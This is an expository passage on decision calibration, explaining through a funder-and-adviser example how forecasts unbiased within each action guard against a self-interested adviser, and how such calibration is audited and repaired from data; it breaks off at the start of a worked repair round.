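# Decision calibration: forecasts that are unbiased for each action they lead to

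## How can a forecast be right on average and still steer a decision?

Decision calibration is a condition on forecasts that somebody will act on. A forecast here is a probability, or a list of expected outcomes, that an adviser states before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasts are decision calibrated if, for every action they lead to, the average forecast matches the average outcome in the cases where that action was chosen. Zhao, Kim and colleagues introduced the term in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They had in mind people who get their predictions from someone else. For example, a hospital that receives disease probabilities from an outside company cannot see how the company built its model, and has its own treatments and costs to weigh.

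Nobody in that story needs to be dishonest, but the same arithmetic matters when the adviser gains from what the decision-maker does. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet give the example of a financial analyst who earns a high commission when an investor buys a particular asset, and whose predictions might therefore favour it. The investor can't refute any single prediction, because an asset with a 70% chance of doing best will fairly often be beaten by another. But the investor can keep a record and check the predictions against it. How far the analyst can favour the asset then depends on which check the investor runs.

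### A funder and an adviser

Suppose a funder has 100 proposed projects, of which 30 would succeed. The funder doesn't know which 30, but an adviser does. The adviser sends the funder a probability of success for each project, and the funder then funds or rejects the project. The funder's payoff is +1 for a funded success, −1 for a funded failure, and 0 for a rejected project.

If the funder takes a forecast *p* as true, funding has an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1, and rejecting has a payoff of 0. Funding is therefore better when *p* is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two actions tie, and we assume the funder funds. The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if one takes the forecast as true. A funder who always plays the best response therefore funds when *p* is 0.5 or more.

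An honest adviser forecasts 1 for the 30 successes and 0 for the 70 failures. The funder funds those 30 projects and earns +30, the most anyone could earn here.

Now suppose the adviser collects a fee for every project the funder funds. Honest forecasts earn the adviser 30 fees. The adviser would like more, but knows the funder will review the record. The funder's simplest check is average calibration, which requires the mean forecast over all cases to equal the mean outcome over all cases. If *f* is the forecast and *Y* is the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), this means E[*f*] = E[*Y*]. Honest forecasts pass this check because both means are 0.3.

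The forecasts are also right on average if the adviser assigns 0.5 to 60 of the failures and 0 to the other 40 projects, which include all 30 successes.

| Adviser | Projects | Forecast | Successes among them | Funder's action | Funder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30 | 1 | 30 | fund | +30 |
| Honest | 70 | 0 | 0 | reject | 0 |
| Deceptive | 60 | 0.5 | 0 | fund | −60 |
| Deceptive | 40 | 0 | 30 | reject | 0 |

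The mean forecast is 60 × 0.5 divided by 100, or 0.3, which still equals the success rate. The funder funds 60 projects, all of which fail, so the funder loses 60 and the adviser's fees double. The adviser can't get more than 60 projects funded this way, because with a mean of 0.3 at most 60 forecasts can be as high as 0.5.

The example doesn't depend on how the funder breaks ties. If the funder rejected projects with a forecast of exactly 0.5, the adviser could forecast 0.51 for 58 failures and 0.01 for the other 42 projects, and the mean would still be 0.3. The adviser has no financial reason to choose these particular 60 projects, because the fee is the same for a funded success and a funded failure. This selection is the worst one for the funder, but average calibration does not rule it out.

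The trick works because the errors cancel. The adviser overstated the expected number of successes by 30 on the 60 failures and understated it by 30 on the other 40 projects. The average error over all 100 projects is therefore zero, even though the funder put money only into the 60 failures.

Sorting by action pulls the errors apart. Among the projects that the funder funded, the mean forecast was 0.5 and the success rate was 0. Among those that the funder rejected, the mean forecast was 0 and the success rate was 0.75. Part of this is visible from the funder's own books: at a forecast of 0.5 each funded project should break even on average, and instead the funder lost 60. The rest requires knowing how the rejected projects would have turned out, which a real funder often never learns. (The check on the overall average has the same requirement, so it is no easier to run.)

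The weak check is familiar in medical statistics, where Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call it mean calibration and rank it lowest of four levels. They also give an example of how an unintentional forecast error can lead to wrong actions at a threshold. Researchers compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The two were about equally good at ranking patients, with NICE Framingham slightly better, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the traditional threshold of 20% predicted risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The adviser's pattern is a harder problem than an across-the-board overestimate like this one, because it doesn't show up in the overall average.

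### Calibration as a test of forecasters

The classical remedy is to check each forecast value separately. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes the test in the form that later writers quote. Of all the days on which the forecast was close to 30%, it should have rained on about 30%, and the same should hold for every other value. Full calibration means that among the cases with any particular forecast value *v*, the mean outcome equals *v*, or E[*Y* | *f* = *v*] = *v*.

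The deceptive adviser fails immediately. Half of the cases forecast at 0.5 should be successes, but none of the 60 were. Of the 40 cases forecast at 0, 30 were successes.

Poor calibration also occurs outside meteorology. In their retrospective *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that occurred 12% of the time.

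Besides helping to catch bad forecasters, full calibration makes it optimal to act as if the forecast were true. Among all the cases with forecast *v*, the mean outcome is *v*, so the average payoff of each action is exactly what the decision-maker would calculate by taking *v* as true. The best response to *v* is therefore the best action for that group. This holds for every *v*, so no other rule for turning forecasts into actions can give a higher average payoff. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, call this the "classical answer" to the question of when a decision-maker can trust a forecast.

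The argument doesn't depend on the funder's particular payoffs, which is a large part of its appeal. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, work through the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one brings a loss of 0.9, so the best response is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. If the forecaster is fully calibrated, even if far from the best possible, someone who has only the forecast to go on should still use the 0.1 threshold, and their average loss will be exactly what the forecasts implied. Someone deciding whether to hold a party outdoors can use the same forecasts with a different threshold.

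Dawid's own theorem bears more directly on honesty. It covers any set of days selected by a rule that uses only what the forecaster could have known before each day's outcome. A forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and reports what he believes must be certain that, over a long enough run, the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will converge. The days on which a forecast leads somebody to a particular action are one such set, because the action comes before the outcome. So an honest forecaster expects to pass a check by action just as much as a check by forecast value. Dawid adds that a forecaster who misstates his beliefs to look calibrated may have some success on the usual test, but has no guarantee on other selections of days.

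This result concerns what forecasters must believe. Dawid found it awkward because it does not allow them to suspect that they might be miscalibrated, even though well-calibrated forecasters are rare in practice. An honest adviser with a bad model of the world can fail every one of these tests.

A forecast can also pass while giving little information. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated. In the funding example, a forecast of 0.3 for each of the 100 projects passes, and the funder rejects all of them and earns nothing. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100% and 0% and is right each time, the other forecasts 50% every day, and both have a perfect calibration score. Foster and Vohra add a forecaster who alternates between 90% and 10% and fails, although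 most people would prefer those forecasts to a constant 50%.

Calibration alone is not proof of expertise. Oakes (1985) showed that for any given forecasting rule, some sequence of outcomes would leave it miscalibrated, but his argument requires the forecast to be predictable. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomise and proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can then become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes.

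One proof, which they give in the later survey, treats forecasting as a zero-sum game against nature. The forecaster can use only the values 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency that followed it, weighted by how often the forecaster used that value. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy (which may itself be random), rounding the true probability to the nearest allowed value would keep the expected loss to about 1/*k*. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in a game of this kind, so some randomised forecasting method achieves the same small loss without knowing nature's strategy.

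If you have nothing better, a good calibration record is a reason to act on an adviser's numbers, but it is weak evidence that the adviser is an expert. Dawid wrote that people often took calibration to be a minimal desirable property, and *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, from June 2026, still describes it as a "natural minimal requirement". That seems about right to me, since calibration is necessary for trust but easy for a clever forecaster to achieve.

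### The price of checking every value

The full check is practical for a single probability. If the adviser forecasts in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible values, and the funder needs enough cases at each. But suppose the funder also wants expected values, each between 0 and 1, for a project's revenue, its punctuality and its effect on jobs. With *d* such quantities, still in steps of 0.1, there are 11 to the power *d* possible forecasts. Three quantities give 1,331 and ten give about 26 billion. With ten, hardly any two projects will share a forecast, even among 100,000. Almost every group then contains a single project, so the funder has no average outcome to compare with the forecast.

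Zhao and colleagues point out that full calibration is hard to certify when forecasts spread probability over many classes, such as possible diagnoses. The data needed grow with the number of distinct forecasts, which can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that any test needs exponentially many samples just to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated. They note that thousands of classes are increasingly common, especially in vision tasks.

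Researchers had conjectured that producing calibrated forecasts from scratch, day by day, would also take exponentially long. Peng (2025) showed in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* that, for a fixed average error ε, a number of days on the order of *d* to the power 1/ε² is enough, up to constants and smaller factors in the exponent, where *d* is now the number of possible outcomes. I doubt this polynomial bound helps much in practice, since an error of 0.1 already makes 1/ε² equal to 100.

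Peng also proved that if the error has to shrink as the number of outcomes grows, the number of days must grow faster than any polynomial. The method makes new forecasts from recent outcome frequencies, so it doesn't help a funder who wants to test forecasts that an adviser has already made.

Sorting forecasts by action keeps the number of groups small. The funder has two actions, so there are two groups, however many quantities the adviser forecasts. With ten quantities, the funder compares ten averages in each group, or 20 in all, whereas full calibration had 26 billion possible groups. Zhao and colleagues start from the idea that differences between forecasts matter only if they could lead to different decisions. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) takes a similar approach, using forecasts that are unbiased on a manageable number of events chosen to suit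 the decision.

Decision calibration is a weaker requirement than full calibration because it ignores some errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 projects a 0.9 chance of success, another 20 a 0.6 chance, and the remaining 60 no chance. Fifteen projects succeed in each group of 20, and none succeed among the 60. The forecasts are not fully calibrated, because both 0.9 and 0.6 should have been 0.75. But they pass the check by action, because the mean forecast and the success rate are both 0.75 among the 40 funded projects and both 0 among the rest. The funder earns +20 and would have funded the same 40 projects with the corrected forecasts. A more cautious funder, who needs a probability of at least 0.8, would have been misled into funding the 20 projects forecast at 0.9, since only 75% of them succeed.

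Checking forecasts by action catches the adviser who put 0.5 on 60 failures. It takes a small fraction of the effort of full calibration but misses some errors that full calibration would catch. Is it enough to make the forecasts safe for the funder to act on, and to stop an adviser with a stake in the answer from steering the choice?

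## What does decision calibration require, and what does it guarantee?

Decision calibration has two definitions. The original compares predicted losses with real ones, and a later one checks that forecasts are unbiased for each action they lead to. The two are equivalent when they cover every decision-maker with a given number of actions. With only one decision-maker, forecasts can satisfy the original definition and still be completely wrong.

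The by-action version requires that for each action *a*,

E[(*Y* − *f*) · 1{best response to *f* is *a*}] = 0.

The term in curly brackets equals 1 when the forecast leads to action *a* and 0 otherwise, so the expression averages the errors from those cases only. If the forecast is a list of expected outcomes, the equation has to hold for every entry. Kiyani and colleagues take this version from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* and call it a "slight strengthening" of the original.

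Zhao and colleagues instead define decision calibration using the decision-maker's losses. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so the funder's payoffs can be used here. Any rule for turning forecasts into actions has an implied payoff, which is its average payoff if outcomes followed the forecast probabilities, and a real payoff, which is its average payoff under the actual outcomes. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a family of payoff functions if the implied payoff equals the real one for every payoff function in the family and every best-response rule drawn from the family. The two must be equal even when one person's payoff function is applied to another person's choices.

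The mixed pairs are important. Suppose all 100 projects are certain to succeed and the adviser forecasts 0 for each of them. The funder rejects them all and misses a payoff of +100. The implied and real payoffs are both 0, so the forecasts pass the original test for a family that contains only this funder. They fail the check by action because the mean forecast among the rejected projects is 0 and the success rate is 1.

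Now add a second funder to the family, who gains 1 from any funded project whether or not it succeeds, and so funds everything. The original definition then also requires the forecasts to give the correct payoff for the first funder under the second funder's rule. They fail because they imply a payoff of −100 for funding everything, while the actual payoff is +100.

Errors can also cancel between actions. Suppose a funder gets 1 for each correct decision (funding a success or rejecting a failure) and 0 for each wrong one. The adviser forecasts 0.9 for 50 projects, of which 40 succeed, and 0.3 for the other 50, of which 10 succeed. The funder funds the first group and rejects the second. The forecasts imply 45 correct decisions in the first group and 35 in the second, for a total of 80. The funder does make 80 correct decisions, 40 in each group, even though the adviser overestimated the success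 rate by 0.1 in both.

The two definitions agree once the family contains all payoff functions with *K* actions. One of these functions pays 1 if the decision-maker funds a project that succeeds, and 0 otherwise. For this function, the implied payoff equals the real payoff exactly when the forecasts are unbiased among the funded projects. The family contains a function like this for every pair of action and outcome, so the original definition implies the check by action. The converse holds because any payoff function is a weighted sum of these simple ones. Zhao and colleagues prove a quantitative version, which states that for any given rule, the largest gap between implied and real payoff, over all payoff functions of a fixed size, equals the size of the error within each action, summed over actions.

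The original definition for all *K*-action payoffs applies the check by action to every possible decision-maker with *K* actions, which is much harder to pass than the check for one funder.

Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, reserve "decision calibration" for accurate estimates of loss and call the check by action "distribution calibration with respect to" a decision. Their example is a warning system in Wisconsin's public schools, which predicts each student's chance of graduating on time and sorts students into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The system fails the check by action because the average prediction within a risk category does not match that category's graduation rate. Whether it predicts losses accurately depends on the loss function chosen for wrong categories, and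 several would be suitable. Derr and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no single right definition. For somebody worried about being steered, though, the check by action is the better choice, because the adviser who forecasts 0 for 100 certain successes cannot pass it.

### Why no swap of actions would have paid

Swap regret is the most the decision-maker could have gained in hindsight by replacing every use of each action with some other action. With the deceptive adviser, who put 0.5 on 60 failures, the funder would have saved 60 by rejecting those projects and earned 30 − 10 = 20 by funding the other 40, which included all 30 successes. The funder's swap regret was therefore 80, or 0.8 per project.

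Decision calibration by action reduces swap regret to zero if payoffs are linear in the outcome, meaning that an action *b* pays *r* × *y* + *c*, where *y* is the outcome and *r* and *c* depend only on *b*. For the funder, funding pays 2*y* − 1 and rejecting pays 0. To prove the result, we take all the cases in which the decision-maker chose some action *a* and check whether another action *b* would have done better in those cases.

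1. Because payoffs are linear, the average payoff that *b* would have earned in these cases depends only on their mean outcome. The same is true of *a*.
2. Decision calibration makes the mean outcome in these cases equal to the mean forecast. So the real average payoff of each action equals the average payoff that the forecasts implied for it.
3. In every one of these cases *a* was the best response, so its implied payoff was at least as high as that of *b*. By step 2, its real average payoff was at least as high too.

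This holds for every *a* and every *b*, so no set of swaps could have raised the total.

The forecasts may still be badly wrong in detail. Suppose 30 of the 100 projects succeed, as before, and an adviser issues these forecasts:

| Projects | Forecast | Successes | Funder's action | Implied payoff | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | fund | +8 | −10 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 27 | fund | +6 | +24 |
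| 60 | 0.05 | 3 | reject | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | | 30 | | +14 | +14 |

The forecasts for the 40 funded projects add up to 27, and 27 of those projects succeeded. The forecasts for the 60 rejected projects add up to 3, and 3 of those succeeded. The forecasts are therefore decision calibrated for this funder, even though every project that the adviser rated highest failed. Rejecting all 40 funded projects would have reduced the funder's payoff from +14 to 0, and funding the 60 rejected projects would have lost 54.

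With only two possible outcomes, every payoff function is linear. With more outcomes, linearity still holds if the adviser forecasts the probability of each one, but it can fail if the adviser forecasts only an average. Suppose a funder gets paid only when a project's revenue exceeds 0.6. A group of projects that all return 0.5 is worthless to the funder, but a group in which half return 1 and half return 0 is not. Both groups have a mean revenue of 0.5, so step 1 fails.

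### What a small error costs

Real forecasts never meet this condition exactly. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the harm when they come close. Let *e* be the largest absolute value of E[(*Y* − *f*) · 1{best response is *a*}] over all actions *a* and all entries of the forecast. Let *L* be the most that any action's payoff can change when the outcome changes by 1 (or, if the outcome is a list, when no entry changes by more than 1). Let |*A*| be the number of actions.

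The proof is the same except at step 2, where implied and real payoffs can now differ. For each action that the decision-maker took, the forecasts misstate the payoff of the replacement by at most *Le* and the payoff of the original action by at most *Le*. Together that is 2*Le*. Summing over the actions gives

swap regret ≤ 2*L*|*A*|*e*.

For the funder, *L* is 2 and |*A*| is 2, so the bound is 8*e* per project. An error of 0.01 limits swap regret to 0.08 per project, or 8 over all 100. The deceptive adviser's error was 0.3 for each action, so the bound is 2.4 per project, while the actual swap regret was 0.8. The bound is loose here partly because it assumes every action's payoff depends on the outcome as strongly as funding's does, but rejecting always has a payoff of 0.

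The error *e* averages over all cases, including those in which the decision-maker chose a different action. An action taken once in 100 cases therefore adds at most 0.01 to *e* when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, however wrong the forecast was. A small *e* protects the decision-maker's average payoff but allows large mistakes about rare actions, which can be serious for some of them, such as emergency surgery.

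*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* had already proved the result for forecasters who don't randomise. Tang and colleagues extend it to forecasters who do, which matters for persuasion because an adviser can often gain by randomising. Because of a misprint, their formal definition of a best response picks the action with the lowest payoff ("argmin") instead of the highest ("argmax"), which their introduction uses and the proof requires.

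They prove the same bound for what they call type regret, the gain from acting as if one had somebody else's payoffs, provided the forecasts are decision calibrated for both people. The original guarantee from Zhao and colleagues is also of this kind: nobody in the family could do better by using another member's best-response rule. If the family has only one member, there is no other rule to use and the guarantee holds trivially, which is how the adviser who forecast 0 for 100 certain successes could satisfy it.

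### Knowing the payoff in advance

Decision calibration also lets the decision-maker know what payoff to expect. In the table above, the funder can use the forecasts alone to compute an implied payoff of +14 before any project has finished, and the actual payoff is also +14. The two rows for funded projects are each off by 18, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel. Zhao and colleagues call this guarantee accurate loss estimation. It follows from step 2 of the proof, applied to the actions the decision-maker actually took.

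They argue that this matters because outcomes often arrive late or not at all. A hospital may be unable to follow up on every patient, but it still has to budget for the consequences of its treatment decisions. In their example, a predictor uses images of skin lesions to give probabilities for seven conditions, and a hospital decides whether to treat. Over random splits of the data, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the probabilities. After the researchers adjusted the predictor for decision calibration, the two losses nearly matched.

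A surprise like the funder's loss of 60 under the deceptive adviser can't happen when the forecasts are decision calibrated.

Other people can also use the forecasts to estimate what the funder's decisions will bring them. This works for anyone whose payoff is linear in the outcome, if the forecasts are unbiased among the funded projects and among the rejected ones. For example, a city that taxes successful projects could forecast its revenue this way, even if it would have funded different projects.

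An estimate can be accurate even when the decisions are bad. The funder who rejected 100 certain successes expected 0 and got 0. Forecasts that are unbiased within each action provide both guarantees, which is a good reason to ask for them rather than for an accurate total alone.

### Older kinds of calibration as special cases

Several older conditions are decision calibration for particular families of losses. Zhao and colleagues prove this for three of them, and the proofs help explain which decisions each condition can support.

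Confidence calibration concerns only the class with the highest forecast probability. Among the cases where that probability is 0.8, the class should be the true one 80% of the time. The matching decision-maker either names a class or says "I don't know". The loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and some β between 0 and 1 for "I don't know". The decision-maker minimizes expected loss by naming the most likely class if its probability is above 1 − β, and saying "I don't know" otherwise.

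For a single β, decision calibration requires the average stated confidence to equal the accuracy over all cases with confidence above 1 − β. The family contains every β, so this must hold above every threshold. If it holds above 0.7 and above 0.8, it must also hold for the cases in between. Narrowing this interval shows that confidence must match accuracy at each confidence value, which is the definition of confidence calibration.

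Classwise calibration applies the same idea to each class separately. For example, of the cases where the forecast gives melanoma a probability of 0.2, 20% should be melanoma, and the same should hold for every other diagnosis and probability. The matching losses come from decisions about one class at a time, with separate penalties for false positives and false negatives and the option to abstain.

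Full calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for all losses with any number of actions. The proof uses a decision-maker who reports a probability for each class and whose loss makes it best to repeat the forecast. Each forecast then leads to its own action, so grouping cases by action is the same as grouping them by forecast.

A doctor choosing among five treatments, each suited to a different mix of diagnoses, is in neither of the first two families. Confidence calibration and classwise calibration therefore don't guarantee this doctor that the best response is a good choice or that the expected loss is right. Full calibration guarantees both, but it requires more data than a choice among five treatments justifies.

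In the funding example, each forecast is a single probability, and funders with different costs have different thresholds for funding. If the forecasts were decision calibrated for every funder, they would be unbiased above every threshold and so, by the threshold argument, fully calibrated. For a single probability, decision calibration is therefore weaker than full calibration only if it covers a limited set of decision-makers. With many classes, it is weaker even when it covers every decision-maker with *K* actions.

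Zhao and colleagues also show how to turn decision-calibrated forecasts into fully calibrated ones, by replacing each forecast with the mean forecast of all cases that lead to the same action. In the table, the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 both become 0.675, and 0.05 stays the same. The new forecasts are fully calibrated because the outcome occurred in 27 of the 40 cases now forecast at 0.675 and in 3 of the 60 forecast at 0.05. They also lead to the same actions, because expected payoffs are linear in the forecast. If funding is the best response to every forecast in a group, it is also the best response to their average.

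On this basis they argue that decision calibration is as strong as full calibration for a decision-maker with a limited number of actions. That is true of the payoff from best responding, which merging doesn't change. But merging also erases the difference between the projects forecast at 0.9 and those forecast at 0.6. That difference was useful in this case, because a funder who knew how the two groups performed would have funded only the projects forecast at 0.6.

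### The safest rule for someone who has only the forecast

Funding only the 30 projects forecast at 0.6 would have earned +24 instead of +14. The guarantee against swap regret does not rule out this improvement, because a swap has to treat all funded projects alike. Under full calibration, no rule based on the forecasts could have beaten the best response, so decision calibration seems to give up an important guarantee.

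Kiyani and colleagues show that it gives up less than it seems to. They consider a cautious decision-maker who sees the forecasts and knows that they are decision calibrated, but has no record of how each forecast value turned out. Many patterns of outcomes fit what this person knows. Here are three of them for the 40 projects with forecasts of 0.9 or 0.6, with the funder's payoff under three rules:

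| Successes at 0.9 | Successes at 0.6 | Best response (fund both) | Fund only 0.6 | Fund only 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 27 of 30 | +14 | +24 | −10 |
| 9 of 10 | 18 of 30 | +14 | +6 | +8 |
| 10 of 10 | 17 of 30 | +14 | +4 | +10 |

A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a higher worst payoff over all the patterns consistent with the guarantee. The best response never gets less than +14. Funding only the 0.6 projects can yield as little as +4, and funding only the 0.9 projects can lose 10.

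The general proof needs three facts. First, the best response earns the same amount under every consistent pattern, because its payoff depends only on the mean outcome within each action, and decision calibration fixes those means. Second, one consistent pattern is always that the forecasts are exactly right, as in the middle row. Third, in that case no other rule based on the forecast earns more than the best response. Every other rule's worst payoff is therefore at most what the best response earns under every pattern, so the best response is minimax optimal among all rules based on the forecast.

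Kiyani and colleagues prove that once decision calibration holds, the safest rule stays the same even if the forecasts pass more calibration tests. Each additional calibration condition rules out some patterns. For example, if the funder learned that the 0.9 forecasts were also correct on average, only the middle row would remain. But no calibration condition can rule out the pattern in which the forecasts are exactly right, and the best response still earns the same under all the remaining patterns, so the three facts still hold.

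Without decision calibration, acting on each forecast may not be the safest rule. If the funder knows only that the forecasts are right on average over all 100 projects, the safest rule is to ignore the individual forecasts and choose the best action for the overall mean. With a mean of 0.3, the funder rejects every project and earns 0. This would have been the right way to treat the deceptive adviser, whose forecasts were also right on average, but a funder who trusted them lost 60.

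The effect of small errors is limited here too. With *m* actions and an error of at most *e* for each, the worst payoff of the best response is at most *mLe* below the best achievable worst payoff. (Both *e* and *L* use Euclidean length to measure the size of a list, which makes no difference for a single probability.) For the funder, an error of 0.01 could lead to a shortfall of up to 0.04 per project.

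The result is a strong argument for taking decision-calibrated forecasts at face value if you know nothing else about them, but a weaker one for a funder who has kept records. Someone who has repeatedly seen the 0.9 forecasts fail knows that they are not exactly right, so the second of the three facts no longer applies. Passing more tests never gives you a reason to depart from the best response, but failing one can. The worst case is also a demanding standard, and a funder who strongly suspects that the adviser overrates its favourites could reasonably accept a lower worst case for a better chance of +24.

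### What decision calibration does not promise

The guarantees concern averages over all the cases that led to an action. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading them as promises about individual decisions. A medical provider who uses decision-calibrated predictions can't tell each patient that their expected loss is low. The supplier of the predictions makes the guarantee to the provider, who treats many patients. Similarly, an applicant whose project received a forecast of 0.05 has no guarantee that this was a fair estimate of the project's chances.

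The guarantees also apply only to comparisons between the best response and other rules that use the forecast alone. A funder who can see each applicant's track record might do better by combining it with the forecast, because a decision-calibrated adviser can be unbiased over all funded projects while overrating newcomers and underrating experienced applicants.

Decision-calibrated forecasts also don't have to be informative. The constant forecast of 0.3, which passes the full check, is decision calibrated for this funder and for any other. Tang and colleagues search for the decision-calibrated forecasts that serve the adviser best, and they rely on the constant forecast to ensure that the search always has at least one candidate. Zhao and colleagues address the problem of uninformative forecasts by also tracking the squared error, which their repair method does not increase.

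An adviser who knows which 30 projects will succeed can therefore withhold that knowledge and still pass. The funder has no swap regret either, since funding all 100 projects would have lost 40.

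## How is decision calibration tested and repaired from data?

To audit an adviser, a funder records every forecast, the action it led to and the outcome. The funder groups the projects by action and compares the mean forecast with the success rate in each group. If the funder always plays the best response to a forecast, the action can be worked out from the forecast, so the audit also works on old forecasts that nobody acted on. For example, a hospital could check a diagnostic model on images with known diagnoses before using it on patients.

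Chance produces some gap between the two means even if the adviser is unbiased. The typical size of this gap is the standard error of the mean, which is at most 0.5/√*n* for *n* independent outcomes between 0 and 1. After 400 uses of an action, the standard error is at most 0.025, so a gap of 5 percentage points is at least two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a gap seriously.

| Bias in the forecasts | Uses of the action needed | Total cases if the funder takes the action half the time | Total cases if the funder takes it once in 100 cases |
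|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 5 points | 400 | 800 | 40,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

At these numbers, a bias just reaches the threshold. With a true bias of 5 points and 400 uses, the observed gap will be less than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the bias 80% of the time takes about 800 uses.

One round of 100 projects is enough to catch the deceptive adviser, who gave 60 failed projects a 0.5 chance of success. Among the funded projects, the gap between the forecasts and the success rate is 0.5, and its standard error is at most 0.065. But if the funder funds 40 projects a year and an adviser overstates their chances by 10 points, the gap is expected to take more than two years to reach two standard errors, and an adviser who knows this can exploit the delay deliberately.

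Rare actions are the hardest to audit, as the last column shows. Fewer uses are needed when the outcomes are nearly always the same. For example, if an action is used on projects of which only 5% succeed, about 76 uses are enough to detect a bias of 5 points. The formula greatly understates the role of chance when projects succeed or fail together, as 400 projects might if they all depend on the same economy.

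If the adviser forecasts ten quantities, about one of the 20 comparisons will exceed two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to three standard errors keeps the risk of any false alarm near 5%, but detecting a 5-point bias then takes 900 uses instead of 400.

The funder also has to find out whether rejected projects would have succeeded, for example by funding a random sample of them. If 5% would succeed, each one funded loses 0.9 on average, so a sample of 76 would lose about 68, more than twice what a perfectly informed funder could earn from 100 projects.

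### Searching over everybody's payoffs

A company that sells forecasts to many users may not know what any of them stands to gain or lose. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed an audit that covers every decision-maker with *K* actions. The auditor doesn't have to go through the infinitely many possible payoff functions.

The largest possible gap between implied and real payoff depends only on the errors within each action, so it is enough to consider the ways in which a rule could group the forecasts. These groupings have a simple shape. The expected payoff of an action is a weighted sum of the forecast probabilities, so the forecasts that favour one action over another all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A decision-maker with *K* actions cuts the space of possible forecasts into at most *K* parts with flat boundaries between them. The audit is a search for the cut that maximises

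Σ ‖E[(*Y* − *f*) · 1{*f* lies in part *a*}]‖, summed over the parts *a*,

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The forecasts pass with tolerance ε if no cut gives a total above ε.

With a single probability and two actions, a cut is just a threshold. In the earlier example, the forecasts were 0.9 for 10 projects that all fail, 0.6 for 30 projects of which 27 succeed, and 0.05 for 60 projects of which 3 succeed. These forecasts pass at the original funder's threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the top group contains 10 projects with 9 predicted successes and no real ones, and the other 90 projects have 21 predicted successes and 30 real ones. Each group is off by 9 successes out of 100 projects, so each contributes 0.09, for a total of 0.18. A search over thresholds would therefore find that these forecasts mislead a more cautious funder who uses 0.8.

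Searching over many cuts raises the risk that one of them looks bad by chance. The risk is limited because flat boundaries can't fit every chance pattern in the data. Zhao and colleagues prove that with *N* cases, *C* classes and *K* actions, the measured total differs from the true one by at most about *K*^1.5 × *C*/√*N* for all cuts at once, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of cases needed is polynomial in *K* and *C* but still large. Taken at face value, the formula gives over 500,000 cases for three actions, seven classes and an error of 0.05. The bound is probably very pessimistic, but the contrast with 400 uses per action shows how much less data an audit needs when the user tells the auditor their payoffs.

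The worst cut is also hard to compute. Zhao and colleagues replace each sharp cut with gradual weights, so that a forecast near a boundary belongs partly to both sides. They can then improve the cut step by step with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Passing the test for all gradual cuts implies passing it for all sharp ones, because a gradual cut can be made arbitrarily steep.

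Gradient descent may miss the worst cut. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum call the method a heuristic and show that an efficient method guaranteed to find the worst cut is unlikely to exist. Even with only two actions, the search is as hard as finding the flat boundary that best separates two kinds of points when no boundary separates them perfectly. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the number of classes. Finding a cut on which the forecasts fail is therefore good evidence against them, which one can check on fresh data, but finding none is much weaker evidence in their favour.

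Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose a weaker condition that an algorithm can check. They replace the sharp thresholds with functions that change at a limited rate. The probability that the forecasts give to any set of classes, such as all malignant conditions, is then close to a fully calibrated forecast of whether the diagnosis belongs to that set. For a fixed tolerance α, the running time is polynomial in the number of classes, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/α, so a strict tolerance still takes a lot of computation.

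This difficulty doesn't arise for a funder with known payoffs, because there is only one cut to check. It also doesn't arise when the forecast is a single probability and there are only two actions, because the auditor can try every threshold.

### The repair loop

Once an audit has found an error, Zhao and colleagues use it to correct the forecasts. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Find the cut with the largest total error, and stop if the total is at most ε.
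2. Within each part of this cut, compute the mean of the outcome minus the forecast.
3. Add this mean to every forecast in the part, and move any forecast that leaves the valid range back to the nearest valid value.
4. Return to step 1 with the new forecasts.

For a single funder with known payoffs, step 1 only requires sorting projects into funded and rejected. Here is one round of the repair on the deceptive adviser's forecasts:

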